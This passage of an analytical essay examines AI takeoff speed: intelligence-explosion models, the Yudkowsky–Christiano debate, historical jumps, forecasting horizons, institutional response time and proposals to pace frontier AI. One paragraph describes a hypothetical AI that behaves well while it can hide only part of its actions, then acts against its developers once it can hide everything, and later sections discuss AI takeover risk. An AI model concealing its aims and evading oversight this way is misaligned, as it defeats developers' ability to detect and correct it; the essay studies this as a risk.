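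This makes an infinite curve implausible, but takeoff could still be fast. If AI research ran ten times as fast as before, with no further acceleration, it would still produce a decade of progress every year. Ord also shows that nobody can tell from a stretch of data whether growth will become infinite, because this depends on how improvements and round times behave later. An *r* of 1.2 measured today is some evidence of acceleration, but *r* could fall below 1 after a few more doublings.

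### Software, chips and factories

If software improvements alone are too weak to keep progress accelerating, AI could also improve and build the hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, distinguish explosions by how much of this AI has to take over:

- In a **software explosion**, AI improves its algorithms, data and training methods while the chips stay the same.
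- In an **AI-technology explosion**, AI also does the research and design work of chip companies, so that existing factories turn out better chips.
- In a **full-stack explosion**, AI and robots also build the factories, mine the materials and produce more chips.

| Explosion | Longest delay in one round | Chance that progress speeds up | Room for improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
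| Software | About 3 months, to train a model | About 50% | 10¹³-fold |
| AI-technology | Many months, to change production and make enough chips | About 75% | A further 10⁶-fold |
| Full-stack | Years, to build factories | About 90% | A further 10⁵-fold on Earth |

A broader explosion is more likely to accelerate, but each round takes longer. Doubling research on chips has historically led to about five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys. That is a much better return than any estimate for software, though part of the research input was equipment rather than thinking. In factories, if robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and any improvement in their design pushes *r* above 1. Scarce materials could lower *r*, but people have usually found ways around such shortages.

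Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research before chip research and factories, because software work is entirely digital and AI companies have records of their own software work. If automating software research is enough to cause an intelligence explosion, takeoff could end before anyone finishes building a new factory. If it isn't, automating chip research and factories could still cause a slower explosion years later, so an *r* below 1 for software doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Their probabilities leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, which seem more likely to affect an explosion that needs mines and construction permits in several countries than one that needs only software.

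Max More, a philosopher who helped found the Extropian movement, was early to argue that such obstacles would lead to a "Surge" rather than a Singularity. He argued that superhuman minds would still have to work through companies, laws, customers and physical experiments, which don't speed up just because someone is thinking faster. This is a good argument against a very rapid full-stack explosion. It is weaker against a software explosion, because a single company could do the work inside its own data centres without asking anyone's permission.

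More's argument applies again when people start using the new systems in the wider economy. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI that is superhuman at everything might not greatly speed up technological progress as a whole, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time. AI could go from human level to far beyond it in a year while the economy takes a decade to change.

### One project or the whole economy

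Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that takeoff will probably be fast and local, with one project pulling far ahead of everyone else. He reasons that an AI able to rewrite its own design would improve the system that makes the improvements, which no human inventor has been able to do. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he allowed for an intelligence explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds" (quoted in Davidson and Houlden).

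One of his comparisons is with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago. For weeks physicists had added uranium and graphite, and every chain reaction had died out because each neutron led, on average, to slightly less than one more. Once the average reached 1.0006, the reaction sustained itself and its power doubled about every two minutes, though the materials had changed only slightly. Similarly, AI research could improve gradually for years and then take off once each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement.

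The reactor also shows why round time matters. Its power took minutes to double because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge seconds after an atom splits, instead of immediately. Without that delay, the power would have doubled about every second, and the physicists would have found it much harder to control. AI training runs could slow takeoff in the same way, unless someone finds a way to do without them.

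Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008, disputed both how fast a takeoff would be and whether it would happen within one project. He argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so a more capable AI also faces harder problems, and its progress need not accelerate. He also thought that useful ability consists mostly of many small pieces of knowledge, more than any single project could accumulate. Developers buy tools and parts from each other and copy each other's ideas, so growth spreads over the economy. Hanson still thought an economy of machine workers might double every month or so, but he expected many people and companies to share in that growth.

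So far, Hanson has been more accurate about location. Advanced AI has required huge amounts of data and expensive chips from specialised suppliers, and several companies have stayed close to the lead. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that models anyone can download trail the best private ones by about four months. But knowledge has mattered in a different way than he expected, because developers got most of it into AI by training general methods on vast amounts of text instead of collecting it piece by piece.

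A close race today might not stay close if progress accelerates. Suppose two companies follow the curve with *r* = 2 and one is always four months behind:

| Time left until the leader's curve reaches infinity | Leader's software efficiency compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 41 months | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 25 times |

With steady exponential growth, a four-month lead would always put a company ahead by the same factor. If growth is faster than exponential, the same four-month lead would put it ahead by a growing factor. Competitors would have to copy faster to keep the gap from growing, and companies that use their best models only internally would be harder to copy.

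### Would weaker systems come first?

Christiano's 2018 argument for a slow takeoff is that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. Someone should therefore build an AI that could transform the world in several years before anyone builds one that could do it in a single year. Many companies would be trying to make money from the weaker systems, so these would already have changed the economy when the stronger ones arrived.

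Human evolution is the most common counterexample to gradual progress. Our brains are only about three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and have much the same structure, yet chimpanzees have far less than a third of our technology. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a modest change in a mind can have an enormous effect. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, so we shouldn't be surprised that they are bad at it. AI companies, by contrast, try to make every model useful, so they would have a strong reason to look for any simple ingredient of general intelligence that a model lacked.

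Weaker systems have indeed come first, and more than a billion people use them, but they haven't yet transformed the economy. The $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July 2026 is roughly a thousandth of world output, and world output is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year needed to double in four years. Christiano assumed that AI would affect many industries before it greatly sped up its own development. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated before most other work, because it is digital, its results are often easy to measure, and AI companies know it better than any other business. If so, AI could improve smoothly, with no missing ingredient, and still fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

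In November 2026, Christiano said that very rapid progress was close. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thought AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape.

In 2023, Tom Davidson built a model for Open Philanthropy to estimate how long takeoff would take. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. The model included growing investment, better chips and AI's gradual contribution to research. Davidson's median was about three years, with roughly a 25% chance of less than one year and a 20% chance of more than ten. This was much faster than most economists expected and much slower than Yudkowsky's scenario.

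Takeoff in this sense ends once AI can do all cognitive tasks. Davidson's later work focuses on what happens after AI fully automates AI research, so its times measure a different period. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues cited a toy model of his in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if a software explosion occurs. The condition matters because in 2025 Davidson put the chance that software progress would keep accelerating at only 50–60%.

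### How often technology has jumped

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how often progress jumps ahead of its earlier trend. AI Impacts looked for such discontinuities in nearly 40 historical trends, many of them in technology. It measured each discontinuity by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

Ten events produced a jump of more than 100 years that held up under different ways of drawing the trend:

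- the Pyramid of Djoser, in the height of buildings
- the SS *Great Eastern*, in the size of ships
- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of 1918 that fired shells higher than anything before it
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge, in length of span
- the atomic bomb, in explosive power per kilogram
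- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a material discovered in 1987 that superconducts at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

About a third of the trends had at least one of these large jumps, and about half had a jump when AI Impacts also counted smaller and less certain ones. Averaged over all the years of data, a trend had a large jump about once in a thousand years, or about a 1% chance in any given decade. The study found no jump of ten years or more in either of its two measures of AI, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition.

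This base rate is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that people suspected had jumped. A jump on one measure may also have little effect. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable carried messages much faster than a ship, but it failed after about three weeks. The atomic bomb is a more worrying precedent, because its jump in explosive power per kilogram changed world politics within days.

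For AI, the larger problem is that the AI Impacts study measured jumps in years of earlier progress and counted only those worth at least ten years. Davidson and Houlden estimate that "effective compute", which combines hardware and software, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a sudden gain of three years' progress would be a thousandfold improvement, roughly the step from one generation of GPT models to the next. The study would not have counted it, because ten years of progress would be a ten-billionfold improvement.

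The study's trends also differ from AI research because AI could help design better AI, whereas bridges and ships like the *Great Eastern* played no part in designing their successors. The low base rate of discontinuities is a good reason to doubt that a single discovery will suddenly take AI from human level to far beyond it. It is much weaker evidence against a takeoff that speeds up through many ordinary improvements, because that doesn't require a discontinuity.

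## What foresight horizons imply about takeoff speed, and the reverse

A takeoff that speeds up through ordinary improvements needs no discontinuity, so it is tempting to conclude that people would see it coming. Writers on the Singularity often argue in this way from how well anyone can foresee a takeoff to how fast it would be, or the other way round. Four of these inferences are common:

- Nobody can know what the world will be like after superhuman AI, so takeoff will be fast.
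- The limit of foresight moves forward as we do, so takeoff will be slow.
- Takeoff will be fast, so there will be no warning.
- Progress follows smooth trends, so there will be warning.

None of them is valid without a further premise. History has fast changes that people foresaw and slow ones that they missed:

| | Foreseen | Unforeseen |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | The first nuclear reactor, 1942 | High-temperature superconductors, 1986–87 |
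| Slow | The growth of computer chips from 1965 | The Industrial Revolution |

Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago counted neutrons as they built a pile of uranium and graphite, and by the afternoon of 1 December 1942 they could tell that the 57th layer would be enough for a self-sustaining chain reaction. They finished that layer overnight. The next day they started the reaction, and its power doubled about every two minutes.

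Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. The highest temperature at which one worked had been 23 degrees above absolute zero since 1973. In 1986, two physicists in Zurich found a material that worked at about 35 degrees, and by early 1987 other groups had reached 93, which many physicists had thought impossible.

Gordon Moore forecast in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year and reach about 65,000 by 1975. The largest chips came within about a factor of two of that. Thomas Malthus's forecast was much less accurate, though the change he faced was slower. He argued in England in 1798, a few decades into the Industrial Revolution, that population growth would keep pushing living standards back down.

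### Unknowable futures and moving horizons

Even slow change can make the future unknowable, so an unknowable aftermath does not imply a fast takeoff. For example, a weaver in 1760, early in the Industrial Revolution, could not have described the world of 1900, although it took 140 years to arrive.

The inference is partly right. If forecasters can foresee a fixed amount of technological change, and their horizon shrinks from 15 years to 5, then change has probably sped up. But this evidence comes from the change in the horizon's length, not from whether people could understand superhuman minds. People might understand such minds no better or worse if they took fifty years to develop.

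Some people believe both that takeoff will be slow and that its aftermath is unknowable. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, an online essay, compares our understanding of future AI to a chimpanzee's understanding of us. It also says that superhuman AI would need years to take over a significant part of the economy, because ordinary computers need energy and power plants take time to build. A commenter objected that the physical limits on computing are so far above today's machines that we can infer little from them about how long takeoff would last. This is a fair objection to the energy argument, but the two beliefs are still consistent.

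Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, made similar-sounding claims in the essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). It opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", then describes a gradual transition in which people get used to each new wonder. "Event horizon" is an odd phrase here if taken in Vinge's sense, because Altman goes on to make forecasts. He expected AI systems that could work out novel insights to arrive in 2026, and thought robots that could do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027.

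Altman seems to use "event horizon" to mean a point of no return. A black hole's event horizon is also a limit on what anyone outside can see, but that meaning doesn't fit his essay. A takeoff can be irreversible at any speed and with any amount of foresight. He also repeats Kelly's observation that exponential growth looks steep ahead and flat behind from any point on the curve.

A foresight horizon that always stays the same distance ahead is compatible with a fast takeoff, though people who find Kelly's observation reassuring tend to infer a slow one. The constant distance only means that the growth rate is constant, and the rate could be very high. If technology doubled every month, forecasters who can see three doublings ahead would always have a horizon of three months. It would recede just as Kelly describes, while technology improved about 4,000-fold a year.

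This could happen in practice. Ord expects an intelligence explosion to settle into a much faster exponential once AI can't shorten the rounds of improvement any further. The horizon would shrink while growth was accelerating, then recede again at its new, shorter length. A forecaster who checked only whether the horizon was receding would notice nothing wrong before or after the acceleration.

### Speed, smoothness and warning

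A fast takeoff could still be predicted, because how long an event lasts doesn't determine how far ahead people can see it. Fermi's team, for example, predicted a nuclear chain reaction that would double in minutes. The forecasters who expect AI to pass the best human researchers in 2027 are trying to do something similar, and if they are right, the world will have had at least some warning of a fast takeoff.

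A weaker version of the inference is correct, though. A fast takeoff makes earlier foresight more important, but doesn't show that such foresight is impossible. During a slow takeoff, people can learn from the early stages and still have time to act on what they learn. If takeoff lasts ten years, a government that notices it in the second year has eight years left. If it lasts 100 hours, any useful warning has to come before it starts, from forecasts about systems that nobody has built yet.

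Smooth trends provide warning only if someone is measuring the right quantity, knows what level of it matters and has time to act before it reaches that level. Fermi met the first two conditions with the reactor. He tracked the average number of new neutrons produced per neutron, which rose gradually as the pile grew, and he knew that the reaction would sustain itself once this number passed 1. A worker who knew only how many bricks were in the pile would also have seen a smooth trend, but could not have told from it that the reaction would become self-sustaining at the 57th layer.

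Nobody knows the equivalent threshold for the AI measures that companies can plot. Most benchmark scores, task lengths and revenue figures have risen fairly smoothly, but no theory predicts the level at which AI research would start to run away. The returns to research, *r*, do have a known threshold of 1, but estimates of *r* are too uncertain to show which side of it AI is on.

### Trends or endpoints

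Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued in an online chat about the value of smooth trends, just after Yudkowsky had written objections to Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds.

Yudkowsky accepted that every breakthrough has precursors. A nuclear reactor that almost worked existed only an hour before the first one that did. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. He also knew of no digital currency from the year before Bitcoin that had 95% of the ideas and a tenth of the transactions. A technology can therefore improve smoothly while its effects go from almost nothing to enormous, and a precursor may come five days before the breakthrough instead of five years.

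He gave the AI-specific example of a system that wants to do something its developers would stop. If it can hide only 95% of what it does, it has good reason to behave well and wait, and the developers see a system that has learned to avoid whatever they dislike. Once it is confident that it can hide everything, it acts. Its behaviour changes all at once, even though its ability to hide grew gradually.

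Christiano replied that we can measure how fast a research field progresses, including AI's contribution, and that at some point AI will double that speed. The next doubling might then take six months, and the one after that three. This is a very fast takeoff by most people's standards, but AI would be only about as productive as human researchers when it overtook them, and doubling its output at that point would take about a year, not a few seconds. Christiano argued that if someone builds a system that can explode in a day, someone else will have built one years earlier that could explode in a month, and the earlier system will already have done so.

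They also disagreed about where breakthroughs come from. Christiano thought that large jumps, such as the one DeepMind's AlphaGo made in the board game Go, happen when a big company enters a field that individual programmers had been working in. He thought such jumps would be much harder to make in an industry that had already invested trillions. Yudkowsky replied that breakthroughs often come from a neglected corner of a large field. In 1903, plenty of people were spending money on better ways to travel, but hardly any of it was going into aeroplanes.

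Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more deeply about what can be forecast far ahead. Christiano trusted forecasts of the path AI would take, made by extending trends in usefulness and investment. Yudkowsky said he was more confident about what happens after AI has risen "out of the metaphorical atmosphere and the turbulence subsides". On this view, the outcome of AI development is much easier to predict than the path, just as it is much easier to predict that a far stronger chess player will win than to predict the moves.

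Five years later, the path looks more like Christiano's. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, to greatly speed up programming before anything more dramatic happened. He also expected investment to rise enormously. Yudkowsky said Christiano's picture of trillions in AI revenue and investment sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on Yudkowsky's own model, because he thought regulation would stop AI from earning that much. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put the value of Anthropic alone at $965 billion in June.

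Christiano forecast the total much better than he forecast who would earn it. He guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, might start at under $10 million a year and double annually, which would have kept it below $320 million in 2026. AI coding products have earned far more than that. He also predicted that the chip designer Nvidia would lose its large markup and do worse than other companies exposed to AI, and suggested the chip manufacturer TSMC for comparison. By late 2025 Nvidia's shares had risen about eightfold, while TSMC's had a little more than doubled.

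None of this refutes Yudkowsky's claim about the endpoint, and it would be hard to find evidence that could. He and Christiano spent much of their conversation trying and failing to find a bet, because Yudkowsky's view implied few distinctive predictions about anything before the end of the world. Christiano complained that someone who claims history has proved them right should be able to predict something in advance. Yudkowsky could still be right, but if only the endpoint is predictable, people who aren't already convinced will get their evidence too late to use it.

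### The olympiad forecasts

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a question they disagreed on, whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) puts his probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. Christiano gave less than a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025.

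Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). According to the announcement in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, OpenAI's model worked under the same rules as the human contestants, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet access. Neither company's system solved the sixth problem, the hardest that year.

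Yudkowsky's forecast of 16% was closer than Christiano's 8%, but neither was good. Their Brier scores on this single question were about 0.71 and 0.85, where lower is better and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. Christiano had agreed beforehand that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, because Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a similar outcome 2.3%, so Christiano's error was not unusual.

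The result is weak evidence about takeoff speed, mostly for reasons Christiano listed before it was known. There was almost no trend in olympiad results to extend, so the question didn't test whether extending trends works. Few people had invested in AI that proves theorems, so it also didn't test whether progress is smooth in fields where many have. Christiano and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods, and were comparing rough guesses about how hard the problems would be for a machine.

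Christiano said that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. An update of that size corresponds to evidence only 2.3 times as likely if takeoff will be hard as if it won't. A gold medal was better evidence about dates, and he expected it to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

Yudkowsky did better on the date of the medal, but the progress leading up to it was closer to what Christiano would have predicted. Google DeepMind's systems had come within one point of gold in 2024. Alexander Wei of OpenAI described a series of tests whose problems take the best people about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes, with the olympiad as the last. AI had progressed through these tests in order, but faster than Christiano expected.

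### Notice and response time

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and argues for stopping the car. The comparison also shows why we can't judge the danger from the speed of takeoff or the length of the foresight horizon alone, since a driver is safe at any speed if the car can stop within the distance the driver can see.

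A society's response time is how long its institutions need to notice a development, decide what to do and do it. Suppose this takes two years and forecasters can see three doublings ahead. Under exponential growth with a doubling time of five years, the horizon is always 15 years, which leaves 13 years to spare.

Under hyperbolic growth, the horizon is seven eighths of the time left until the singular date *T*. It falls to two years when:

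⅞ × (time left) = 2, so time left = 16/7 ≈ 2.3 years

After that, forecasters can see less than two years ahead, so institutions will be too late for anything they haven't already started on. Developments in the last three and a half months before *T* never get two years' notice.

The same calculation shows whether it helps more to forecast better or to respond faster:

| Doublings forecasters can see | Response time | Time left when notice becomes too short |
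|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 3 | 2 years | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 1 year | 14 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 7 months |

Going from three doublings of foresight to ten is a huge improvement in forecasting, but it adds only three and a half months before notice becomes too short. Halving the response time adds almost 14 months. Better forecasts are valuable early on, but near the end it is more valuable to have institutions that respond faster.

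Exponential growth is also dangerous if it is fast enough. If forecasters can see three doublings ahead and a response takes two years, their notice is always too short when the doubling time is under eight months. The length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled about every 3.6 months, and at that pace three doublings take less than 11 months. A two-year response time is therefore dangerous at anything like the present pace, unless forecasters can see about seven doublings ahead. Three doublings is only an illustrative figure, so this doesn't prove that it is already too late to respond.

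Covid-19 is an example of a fairly predictable trend that moved faster than the response to it. In March 2020, cases in many countries were doubling about every three days, so three doublings took about nine days. Epidemiologists understood this kind of growth well. Moderna had designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January, but US regulators authorised it only in December, after trials. Yudkowsky cited the vaccines to argue that faster design would help little when most of the delay comes from other steps. He also doubted that governments would respond to AI as sensibly as AI forecasters imagine, since they hadn't rushed to build more vaccine factories even after rich countries had secured their own doses.

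In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, likens political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. He writes that four years earlier AI could barely write a sensible line of code, and that it now does most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

A faster takeoff also leaves a government that responds slowly further behind. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect human-level systems soon but think they will take a long time to transform the physical world. She proposes measuring takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old pace, fields such as batteries and robotics would make in each calendar year after AI had automated the thinking. By this measure, a government that takes two years to act would fall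 three years behind if each calendar year brought one and a half years of progress, and 20 years behind if it brought ten.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano defended slow takeoff for years but now thinks that very little time may be left. In November 2026, he said in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth. Anyone who tried to stop them, even the US president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

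In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano estimated about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that time at nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if companies take no precautions that would slow them down. He also thought that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough to notice when things were going wrong and respond properly. This worry about response time would apply even if his forecast of the technology were perfect.

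Christiano's warning is broadly consistent with his earlier view of takeoff speed, but he now expects it to happen sooner. In 2021 he already expected AI to speed up research in steps of perhaps 12, 6 and 3 months, which is a short takeoff even without a sudden jump. In early 2022 he gave a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, and he now gives a higher chance to something more extreme by late 2027. He may be wrong about 2027, but he is one of the most careful advocates of smooth trends and he moved his forecast more than a decade earlier in under five years, so smooth trends evidently don't guarantee much notice.

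### Trying for a soft takeoff

People can also try to change the speed of takeoff. Vinge wanted a soft takeoff mainly because a hard one might be impossible to plan for rationally. He imagined that a hard takeoff could begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup or at the climax of an arms race, and no one would have chosen the timing of any of these with safety in mind.

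Vinge thought banning research was futile and preferred to encourage "intelligence amplification", technology that makes people more capable. In effect, he was proposing to shorten people's response time rather than lengthen the takeoff. Thousands of researchers were already working on intelligence amplification, and it might let people keep up as the transition approached. Vinge admitted that this might not slow anything down, but it would allow some thought and control during the transition. The internet could also let very large numbers of people follow events and offer advice.

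Vinge took seriously an objection from his friend Mike Gannis, who pointed out that people carry millions of years of violent evolution in their brains, and that machines designed from scratch might be less destructive than enhanced humans. Vinge answered that secret military research was impossible to ban, so public research deserved a lot of encouragement, and that the benefits should reach as many people as possible. Today's AI systems make the researchers who use them more capable, but they also speed up the research those people are trying to keep up with, so it isn't clear that they help people respond faster relative to the pace of events.

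Amodei wants to slow the takeoff itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined US legislation based on five principles, one of which is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

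A wait of this kind lengthens each round of improvement, which AI could otherwise make shorter and shorter. Because the wait doesn't shrink however capable the models become, Ord's reasoning implies that growth can no longer reach infinity on a definite date. Amodei calls the wait a "control rod", after the rods that absorb neutrons in a nuclear reactor.

Growth could still be extremely fast even if new models can't be used for research right away. Suppose that AI does all the research, that its percentage gain each month is proportional to the ability of the models doing the work, and that without a delay its ability would reach infinity in 24 months. Without the delay, it would become 100 times as capable just before month 24, and the last tenfold improvement would take about two months. If the research always has to use models that are at least two months old, AI takes about 30 months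 to become 100 times as capable, and the last tenfold improvement takes more than four months. That extra time is far too short for an institution that needs two years.

Detailed modelling gives similar results. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, both estimated how long the wait would delay particular milestones:

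| Wait | Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland) | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months or more | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months or more | Up to about 5 months | |

The delays are modest because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. For later milestones, the delays are longer than the wait because slower progress in one round leaves the next round with weaker researchers. The two sets of estimates agree partly because both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent evidence. Lifland assumed the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which he considers generous.

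This is too little by Amodei's own standard. Gould and Bostock quote his September essay, which says that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait gains about four months, and Anthropic has so far promised only a 14-day version, as an experiment. Häggström now compares Amodei's proposal to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models will be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would delay that by only 84 days, even if all research stopped during them.

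Besides adding to the total delay, a wait gives testers a fixed period to examine each model before it helps to build the next one. If they can find a serious problem in 50 days, a 60-day wait lets them catch it in time. Without the wait, the model might already have helped to build its successor by then. How much this helps depends on whether testers can find such problems at all, and whether anyone would then stop the company from going ahead. Amodei's outline includes independent testing and a government power to block dangerous training, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, still considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

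Lifland wants to go much further, with a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international agreement. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei believes a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because it would sacrifice great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Their disagreement rests partly on how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely, and there is no good baseline for forecasting that.

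Competition makes any voluntary slowdown difficult. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI leaders that progress may have to slow down, although no company can risk slowing down alone. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have therefore asked the US government to help build the tools a slowdown would need. Bloomberg notes that critics have also long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Companies may well have such motives, but a binding rule with outside inspectors would slow them down regardless.

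The timing of any pause also matters. In a debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil that Patel hosted, one argument against pausing now was that people still wouldn't understand what was at stake. More capable systems might convince them, and might also help with safety research. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms immediately. He argues that their security is too weak to protect a superintelligence, or the methods for building one, from theft. If a company waits until an intelligence explosion is under way to slow down, someone else could steal its work and carry on. Improving security takes time, so companies would have to start improving it well before they had clear evidence that they needed to stop.
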